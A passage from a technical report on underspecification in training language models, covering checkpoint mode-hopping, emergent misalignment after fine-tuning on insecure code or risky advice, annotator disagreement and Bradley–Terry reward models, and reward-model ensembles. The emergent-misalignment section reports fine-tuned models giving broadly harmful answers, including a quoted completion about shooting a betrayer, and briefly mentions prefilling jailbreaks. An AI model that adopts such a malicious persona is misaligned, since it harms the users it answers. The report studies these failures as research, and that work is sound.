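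The copies' loss fell throughout training, even while their predictions were diverging. For example, suppose two words are equally likely to come next and two others never occur. Two untrained models both give each of the four words a probability of 25 per cent, so they agree. After some training, one model gives 70 per cent to the first possible word, the other gives 70 per cent to the second, and each gives 10 per cent to every other word. Each model's divergence from the true distribution has fallen from 0.69 to 0.64, but the divergence between the models has risen from 0 to 1.17.

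Copies of larger models converged again faster in the last phase, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Copies agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended further apart than before training. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of the two unstable runs in their sample, so the largest size may converge better than their figures suggest. However, the largest size has only 410 million parameters, far fewer than current models, so these findings may not apply to them.

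### Sudden changes within one run

Wen and colleagues found instability in much larger models without changing the seed. They tested checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from the pretraining of OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). Each of their six kinds of test set a shallow rule against the intended task.

| What the prompt contains | Test question | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
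|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the labels swapped | "a smile on your face" | positive | negative |
| Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Claims that are obviously true or false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | false | true |
| No examples | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
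| About 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who is your doctor? | none fixed | that figure's doctor |

OLMo3-32B scored 81 per cent on the sums after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Each interval added less than 1 per cent to the text the model had processed. The researchers call such reversals mode-hopping. On the historical figures, after 2 trillion tokens the model could name Hitler from the facts about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions varied between 20 and 95 per cent from one checkpoint to the next.

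Several checks make it unlikely that these swings are measurement noise. The checkpoints' scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable. For all but the historical figures, the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so badly formatted output cannot explain the swings. The swings also remained when the researchers measured the gap between these probabilities instead of counting correct answers. One more training step hardly changed the results, even with a very large step size, so the low scores do not come from saving the model at an unlucky moment. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

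The word "mode" misleadingly suggests that the whole model switches at once. The correlation across checkpoints was strong only between paraphrases of one dataset. It was 0.43 between two datasets of film reviews with swapped labels, and close to zero between film reviews and topic labels. All 494 sums also have the same format, so a shift in the balance between two rules can change nearly every answer together. Not every model swings like this in every setting. Boglioni and colleagues saw accuracy on shifted data oscillate when they fine-tuned OPT, but not when they fine-tuned OLMo2.

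The choice of checkpoint can affect what a model learns afterwards. Wen and colleagues selected two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. They gave both the same further training in mathematics, then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent and the later one 29.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25. After general chat training, the earlier checkpoint also resisted prefilling attacks better, scoring 53 per cent to the later one's 21. In these attacks, an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pretrained model on both tests. These results are encouraging for choosing checkpoints with little compute, but they rest on a handful of checkpoints from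 one model.

### Underspecification or limited capacity

Wen and colleagues attribute mode-hopping to competition for capacity. On their account, a model has room for a limited number of circuits (groups of weights that together perform one computation). Circuits that do the task compete with pattern-copying circuits that formed early in training, and the most recent data can determine which kind prevails. As evidence, they found that the 7-billion-parameter model kept copying patterns on several tests where the 32-billion-parameter model often did the task.

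They also tried to control the outcome by continuing pretraining from an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo3-32B on three selections of data. With randomly chosen data, the model's accuracy on the sums kept fluctuating. It settled on copying when trained on data that had favoured copying in the original run, and on doing the task when trained on data that had favoured the task. The experiment was small and covered only the sums, but it shows that the choice of data can determine which rule the model follows.

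Underspecification and competition for capacity are compatible. Checkpoints with nearly the same loss but opposite behaviour fit this report's definition of underspecification, whatever causes the change. Competition is a hypothesis about why training arrives at one near-optimal solution rather than another. If lack of capacity were the whole cause, a large enough model would have room for both circuits and could learn when to use each. The evidence is mixed. Larger models did the intended task more often, but they still switched between behaviours on harder tasks, and they had no advantage over smaller models that had used the same amount of computation.

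OLMo3's pretraining data were randomly shuffled, so two successive stretches of 20 billion tokens should have almost the same composition. If the small differences between them can reverse the model's behaviour, the loss is probably almost the same for both rules.

Wen and colleagues tried to identify the better checkpoints by their simplicity, using several measures of complexity based on the model's internal activity and on its gradients (how the loss responds to small changes in the weights). Taking the best layer for each measure, they found average correlations with correct answers of 0.35 to 0.56. Random numbers gave about 0.4 under the same procedure, so these measures are of little use for choosing a checkpoint.

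### Narrow habits and broad personas

Fine-tuning can leave open how far a behaviour should extend. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on answers that contain insecure code. The examples fit both a narrow habit of writing insecure code and a malicious character who would also write it, so the model could learn either. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after this kind of fine-tuning, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

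In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A version fine-tuned on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while one fine-tuned on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun and shooting them.

The malicious character probably comes from pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers searched GPT-4o's internal activity for patterns that push it towards misaligned answers. The most effective pattern was most active on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related patterns in four open-weight models and traced them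 to stories about villains and domination. Amplifying single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal.

It is less clear how open the choice between habit and persona is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and compared them with versions fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. A significant result with only one seed doesn't prove that the seeds differ, so these counts may overstate how much the outcome depends on chance. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, became 1.34 points worse on a ten-point scale with one seed (not significant) and 2.29 points worse with the other (significant). Wen and colleagues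 provide better evidence that small differences in the starting model matter. They applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to many pretraining checkpoints, and it made some more misaligned and others slightly safer.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They varied the learning rate schedule to try to find the narrow solution, in which the model gives such advice without becoming misaligned more broadly. No run had clearly less misalignment at an equal or lower training loss, and misalignment generally rose as the loss fell. The paper also cites earlier work in which the broad solution was easier to reach than the narrow one, which resembles the simplicity bias of image classifiers.

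This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that stopping training early can prevent misalignment. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93 per cent of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. The two papers probably differ because they measure success differently. A model that already writes insecure code reliably can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so two checkpoints can perform almost equally well on the task but have clearly different losses. Whether the safer one belongs to the near-optimal set then depends on which measure the developer cares about.

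The training data also affect how far the behaviour spreads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27, 35 and 27 per cent of prompts from other fields, respectively. Insecure code has a weaker effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite results from James Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42 per cent after training on medical data.

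The format of the training data also affects how models generalise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment when the researchers rewrote advice as coding tasks, or coding tasks as advice, without changing the content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A distinctive format may make it easy for the model to confine the behaviour to similar prompts, but neither result establishes this as the cause.

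### A regular line between domains

Despite this variation, the spread of a persona can be surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe advice in one domain or to agree with whatever the user believes. They then measured how often the behaviour appeared in the training domain and in others. Like Miller and colleagues in their work on accuracy, they put both rates on a probit scale, and found an approximately straight line:

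probit of rate in new domain = α + β × probit of rate in training domain.

The line had an R² of 0.97 across all five models and many training settings when models that had learned unsafe medical advice answered questions about home repairs. For 14 pairs of domains, R² was at least 0.9. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the line, so using these settings to limit the spread of a behaviour will usually weaken it in the training domain as well.

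As with the accuracy line, the high R² partly reflects the wide range of models. Their learning rates ranged from 0.00000001 to 0.01, which left some practically unchanged and others thoroughly retrained. A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. In this test, the median R² was 0.94 for excessive agreement and 0.67 for unsafe advice. For unsafe advice, 7 of 50 predictions were worse than using the held-out model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points.

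The slope also depends on which layers are trained. For medical advice and home repairs, it was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. They then paired runs whose rates of unsafe advice in the training domain differed by at most 2 points. Across all pairs, training the last layers instead of the first reduced unsafe advice in other domains by a median of only 2 points. The median reduction was 28 points among pairs in which both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain. Those models would look the same in a test on the training domain but behave very differently in other domains, so the regular line for ordinary fine-tuning does not rule out underspecification.

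The study does not show how much retrained copies vary around the line, since the only seed it lists for the main fine-tuning setup is 0. A developer also needs measurements from a new domain before fitting a line for it. The rates also depend on the instructions given to the AI judge. On the same 547,156 responses, the judge classed 25.4 per cent as unsafe under one set of instructions and 4.3 per cent under another, although both sets gave roughly straight lines.

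### Why repeated sampling can miss an ambiguous request

A user's request can also fit several interpretations. A common way to detect this is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, in versions with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. When a model wrote ten programs per task, all ten behaved alike for 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the tasks, so the method failed on those tasks. With 25 programs per task, the range was 23.8 to 61.6 per cent.

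One task in the original benchmark asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of either kind. The benchmark's tests show that its creators wanted the largest whole number. The task description permits both readings, but because the model's programs agree, repeated sampling would suggest that the description is clear.

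Sampling shows how uncertain a model is about its answer, not how many answers the request permits. If a model adopts a second interpretation with probability r, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − r)^k. For r = 0.1, that is 35 per cent with 10 samples and 7 per cent with 25. To be 95 per cent confident that all other interpretations together have a probability below 1 per cent, a developer needs about 300 samples that all agree, which the researchers estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, sampling would not reveal an interpretation that the model never considers.

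Agreement is harmless when the program does what the user wanted. But on the flawed MBPP descriptions, the models agreed on a wrong program for 23 to 55 per cent of the tasks, compared with about a tenth for the original descriptions. These rates may not apply to ordinary requests, because the researchers introduced the flaws deliberately and contradictory descriptions may be rarer in practice.

These failures limit systems that ask for clarification only when samples disagree. In a simulation of one such system, using GPT-4.1-mini and an artificial user who knew the intended program, the success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent, still far below the 75.8 per cent achieved with the original descriptions. For 23 per cent of these tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking anything. When it did ask, the question could fail to address the actual error.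 For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the system will ask about empty lists.

Concrete examples in the request seem to help more. Descriptions in HumanEval, another programming benchmark, include sample inputs with the correct outputs. Making these descriptions vague lowered the models' first-attempt success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with 36 to 67 points for the flawed descriptions in MBPP. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the researchers also credit the examples with making up for some of the missing information.

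## What a reward model learns from people who disagree

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, which gives a preference pair. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators often disagree, but a standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it has to combine their preferences. The training loss determines how it combines them, usually without the developer having thought about it.

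### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(a) is the score of response a, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training searches for the scores that minimise the average of

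−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all preference pairs. If the data contain only two responses and 60 per cent of annotators prefer a, the best lead for a is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. Two reward models can therefore give one response very different scores and still predict the same preferences between responses.

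A 60 per cent probability of preferring one response to another can describe one person who wavers or a population of people who each have a firm opinion. Lee and colleagues use the second reading. In their model, each person scores a response by adding a fixed personal bonus to its shared reward. The bonus for each response is drawn at random from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). Each person always chooses the response with the higher total, and the share of people who choose a given response is exactly its Bradley–Terry probability.

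### What anonymous labels leave open

Suppose the labels comparing two responses split evenly, and each label comes from a different, unnamed annotator. At least three kinds of population would produce these data.

| Population | Labels favouring a | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
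| Two firm, opposed groups | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie but has to pick | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous labels can provide only the first two columns of figures, which are identical. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no method can use anonymous forced choices to tell such populations apart, however many labels it has. Asking some annotators the same question twice reveals how much of the disagreement is stable, and letting them abstain reveals hidden ties. The researchers checked this only on synthetic data. Their proof also assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on remembering the first, so in practice the preferences of people who want to seem consistent will look more stable than they are.

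Adding more responses does not solve the problem if annotators still compare them two at a time. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even though everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. A review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cites a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the mix of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more.

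### The Borda theorem

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or a lapse of attention. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to labels affected by hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another option.

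The theorem assumes a finite set of options, unlimited labels, and pairs drawn with equal probability. It also assumes that the model can give any score to each option, whereas a real network scores all responses with the same weights. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that a best solution exists.

The proof is short. Let p(a, c) be the share of labels that favour a over c. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives, apart from the penalty,

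Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c).

Both sums run over all options c and count the comparison of a with itself as one half. The equation means that the model predicts the right total number of wins for each option, but not necessarily the right number against each opponent. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. The penalty adds a term that also increases with the score, so it doesn't change the order.

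Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the scores that minimise the loss, with A's score set to zero.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

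The reward model ranks B above A and predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do. More labels would not correct this, because no set of scores for A, B and C fits the data. Since 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer A to C, B and C would need equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C.

The result also depends on which responses are in the dataset. If pairs are not equally likely, wins against common responses count for more, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines a Borda score with these weights. In the example, if A and B are equally common and C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, A ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A developer who generates many weak responses like C, perhaps by sampling from a poor model, will therefore help B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)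 lists this sensitivity to near-copies among Borda count's known weaknesses.

### Compromise, majorities and strength of feeling

It is debatable whether choosing B is a mistake. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same preferences in a story about five people choosing a colour, and presents the outcome as counterintuitive. But A is the last choice of 40 per cent of people, and B is nobody's last choice, so B could well be the better compromise for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer. The problem is that the developer never decided to prefer compromises to majorities.

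Borda count also does not account for how strongly people feel. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its mostly well-off users whether they want to read about a grant for low-income students. Most would rather not, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant. Better statistics cannot fix this, because the same labels can come from users with different average utilities. Suppose response a is worth 0 to everyone. If b is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, b is better on average. If b is instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, a is better on average, but the labels split evenly in both cases. The researchers prove that the fitted ranking agrees with average utility when the variation between people is independent and has the same distribution for every response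 (with a mild condition on its shape), but divisive responses violate these assumptions.

People can also exploit the rule. If the 60 per cent who favour A pretend to rank C above B, the Borda scores become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so A wins.

Developers who want a different voting rule do not always need different data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the shares p(a, c) are enough to compute several rules based on majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy in which reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss makes the fitted ranking respect majorities. Reweighting can only do this where the majorities are consistent. The same paper cites a result that cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, become almost certain under general preferences as the pool of annotators grows.

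### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores.

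The three-response example shows how comparisons can reveal a spread of opinion. A beats both B and C only 60 per cent of the time, even though B always beats C. That makes sense if opinions of A vary widely. If A has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, and B and C have means of 0 and −0.04 and standard deviations of 0.01, the formula predicts that A beats B 60 per cent of the time and C 61 per cent, and that B beats C 99.8 per cent of the time. A now has the highest mean, but a developer who wants to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike can choose B by comparing first percentiles instead, which are about −2.1 for A and −0.02 for B.

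To test the method, the researchers used a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts revealed which criterion applied, so GPT-3.5 relabelled half the data by the opposite one. In the version with means and standard deviations, the text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower share on the combined data indicated that the input was missing something, although the method had no information about the criteria.

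They also collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help), each pair with one safe and one unsafe response.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by the first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
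| Ten scores, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, judged by the first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ten-score version clearly improves on the standard model, while the other version beats it by only nine pairs. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these scores, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown. Caution is also easy to justify for jailbreaks, where harmlessness should take priority, but judging by a low percentile penalises any response that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs.

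The method did less well with real annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained the mean-and-deviation version on two datasets with several labels per pair. It predicted 53 and 57 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 66 and 68 per cent for standard models. The paper's improved version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred a response, matched the standard models' accuracy. It was still only modestly good at identifying divisive pairs, scoring 0.62 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

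The size of the spread also has no fixed meaning. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per response, one for whether it clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar, are enough to fix the scale. In their experiments these labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the scale reflects those models' standards as well as the annotators'.

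Even a perfectly measured spread is not enough to predict what a given user wants, which requires information about that user. The model makes the same prediction for someone from the 60 per cent who love A and someone from the 40 per cent who dislike it. The spread does not even prove that users fall into two fixed groups, since the labels would look the same if everyone wavered about A.

### Taste, missing context and mistakes

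How a developer should respond to disagreement depends on its cause.

| Cause | Example | If the same person labels the pair again | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | an annotator overlooks a false statement | the label may change | more labels, better checking |
| Missing context | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | probably the same label | asking what the user meant |
| Taste or values | a long or a short answer about buying a necklace | the same label | adapting to the user, or a deliberate policy |

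In the database request, which comes from Zhang and colleagues' data, one response described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command prompt. The user could have wanted either. Repeated labels from the same person would separate most mistakes from disagreements caused by missing context or different values. They would not separate missing context from values, because a person who reads the request one way will probably read it the same way next time. Saravanan and colleagues likewise note that their measure of stable disagreement can reflect different readings of a task as well as different values.

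Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length played a part in 38 and 44 per cent respectively, an underspecified request in 20 and 22 per cent, and errors in the responses in 14 and 24 per cent. These percentages are rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6), but treating all disagreement as noise would clearly be wrong.

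Standard reward models treat disagreement between annotators much like noise. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, they favoured one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A common cause is that developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a unanimous one. But the problem remained when the researchers trained the models on every individual label.

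### Equally accurate models, different choices

The scores discussed so far were the best possible fit to the data, but real training stops at one of many near-optimal solutions. The choice among them adds a second source of underspecification. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, making 25 reward models per task. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4 per cent held-out accuracy for summaries of online posts and 69.2 per cent for an assistant's replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

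The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 16 new responses. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Random choices would differ 94 per cent of the time, so the models did agree to some extent. But each model gave its chosen responses clearly higher scores than the other models did, especially models from a different pretraining run. This suggests that the differences were not just harmless choices between equally good responses.

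Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an unrelated error, and that each has a standard deviation of one unit across responses. The highest of 16 scores is on average 2.5 units above the mean. Half of that lead is quality and half is error, because picking the highest score also favors responses with large positive errors. A second reward model with independent errors would score the same response only 1.25 units above the mean on average. If it shares some of the first model's errors, as models from the same pretraining run seem to, its score will be higher, which gives false reassurance.

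Newer models show a more systematic version of this effect. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every possible one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. In earlier work they had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama preferred variants of "Freedom". Across 54 such prompts, Llama-based models tended to favour words about achievement and Gemma-based models words about relationships, despite similar performance on a standard benchmark.

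To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and shrank with training, but it seemed to take about 100,000 preference pairs or more to bring it down. With Qwen, a third starting model, a gap remained even after 100,000 pairs. Preference data can therefore reduce some of the differences that come from pretraining, but only in large amounts. One-word answers are unlike ordinary chatbot use, so it is harder to tell how much these leanings affect longer responses.

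Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, show that ten identically configured reward models gave widely varying scores to one response about the creators of Superman. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount doesn't affect the loss, so some of the variation may be meaningless.

### Optimising against one reward model

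RLHF puts more pressure on a reward model than choosing among 16 responses does. It changes the chatbot's weights to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(new chatbot ‖ original chatbot),

where the KL term penalises moving away from the original chatbot and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As the chatbot changes, it writes responses less and less like those that the annotators compared. In other words, the training itself creates a distribution shift, and it moves towards whatever this particular reward model overrates. This makes it more like the adversarial shifts discussed earlier than like a random one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about the chatbot's responses as RLHF went on, particularly when λ was small and when the models came from different pretraining runs.

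Combining several reward models reduces the problem. In the same experiments, ensembles of five beat single models, and ensembles from different pretraining runs beat ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. The ensembles still kept errors that all their members shared. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. Banerjee and colleagues instead penalise changes more heavily where an ensemble's scores vary. In a toy problem with three possible responses, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting point from 39 to 0.15 per cent, though the size of the drop depends on the error levels they chose. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, their method's results varied less between training runs.

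*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models and found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicts how well they choose among sampled responses. For RLHF, it also matters whether the reward model and the chatbot come from the same family of models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model can rank every pair correctly but give nearly equal scores to all the responses a chatbot is likely to write. The chatbot then has little to learn from, and they prove that it can improve more slowly than with a much less accurate reward model. Because chatbots differ in the responses they are likely to write, the best reward model for one may be a poor one for another.

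If an ensemble's members differ because they have learned different annotators' preferences, averaging their scores reproduces the consensus score and its problems. Lee and colleagues simulated annotators who disagreed and found that the ensemble's average came close to the consensus, while individual members captured distinct annotators' preferences.

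## Keeping several interpretations of the data in one network

Averaging is usually the reason for building an ensemble. Whether it helps depends on why the members differ. Suppose each of K members predicts a number, each member's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K.

The second term shrinks as K grows because independent errors cancel. The first term comes from errors that the members share, so adding members does not change it.

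The calculation changes when members learn different interpretations of the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 reward model heads follow interpretation A and 40 follow interpretation B, and the two interpretations disagree on 30 per cent of a user's preference pairs. Each head also makes independent mistakes on 10 per cent of the pairs. For a user whose preferences match A, a majority vote is right almost every time, while a single A head is right 90 per cent of the time. For a user whose preferences match B, the vote is right on only about 70 per cent of pairs, so any single B head would be better. Adding more heads in the same proportions would not help that user.

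### One good head against the average

Lee and colleagues looked for this effect in real reward models in their work on hypothesis reweighting. They attached 100 heads to each of three existing models, trained them on a standard preference dataset, and tested them on RewardBench, a suite of 27 preference datasets covering chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Original model | Uniform ensemble | Best single head |
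|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 |

The uniform ensemble never beat the original model, while the best head beat the uniform ensemble by 2.4 to 4.7 points. But the researchers used the test answers to pick the best head, so these figures are an upper bound and partly reflect luck. If 100 heads all had a true accuracy of 90 per cent and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 97 per cent on a test of 100 pairs. Heads on one backbone share many mistakes, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

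However, the differences between the heads are too large to be due to chance. Across 21 of the datasets, the gap between the most and least accurate head averaged 73 percentage points. On a dataset about refusing offensive requests, one head got every pair right and another got every pair wrong. The heads therefore represent very different preferences, including some that hardly any user would want, so calling every head a valid interpretation of the data is an overstatement.

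### Heads with a fixed random part

The simplest ensemble consists of separately trained networks. For a model with 2 billion parameters, 100 copies would have 200 billion parameters in total. Heads on a shared network need much less computation, because the shared part, called the backbone, runs only once per input, however many heads there are.

The drawback is that heads trained on the same features and labels tend to learn the same function. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a remedy for ensembles in general. Each member k outputs

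f_k(x) = g_k(x) + β·p_k(x),

where g_k is an ordinary trainable network and p_k is a prior network, whose random weights never change. The prior scale β sets the size of the random part. Training adjusts g_k until the sum fits the labels, so on the training data g_k learns to cancel p_k. On unfamiliar inputs the cancellation is incomplete, and the members give different answers.

The tiny cow-and-camel classifier from earlier shows what the scale does. Its two inputs are 1 for the shape of a cow and 3 for grass, with the signs reversed for camels and sand, so ordinary training always ends with the background rule. Now give each head a fixed random part with weights βa and βb, where a and b come from a standard normal distribution, and start the trainable weights at zero. Training changes the trainable weights in the ratio 1 to 3 until the head outputs exactly +1 for cows on grass and −1 for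 camels on sand. For a cow on sand, the head then outputs

β(1.8a − 0.6b) − 0.8,

and a positive number means "cow".

| Prior scale β | Heads that output "cow" for a cow on sand |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.1 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 10 | 48% |

Every head fits the training pictures perfectly at every prior scale. A small scale leaves the simplicity bias in place, while a larger one produces heads that classify the cow on sand differently. But at a scale of 10, the outputs for the cow on sand have a standard deviation of 19, compared with outputs of 1 on the training pictures. At that scale, the heads' outputs on new pictures are almost entirely random.

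Osband and colleagues wanted this randomness for exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward. In one test, the agent had to move right at every step, for up to 60 steps, to earn a reward, and each earlier move right carried a small penalty. An ensemble without priors can learn to predict zero reward everywhere, which gives the agent no incentive to explore. With priors, some member usually overestimates the value of an unvisited state, which leads the agent to explore it. Only the ensemble with additive priors performed well on the longest versions of the task. They also proved that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, training on noisy copies of the labels with a random prior gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of models that remain plausible after seeing the data.

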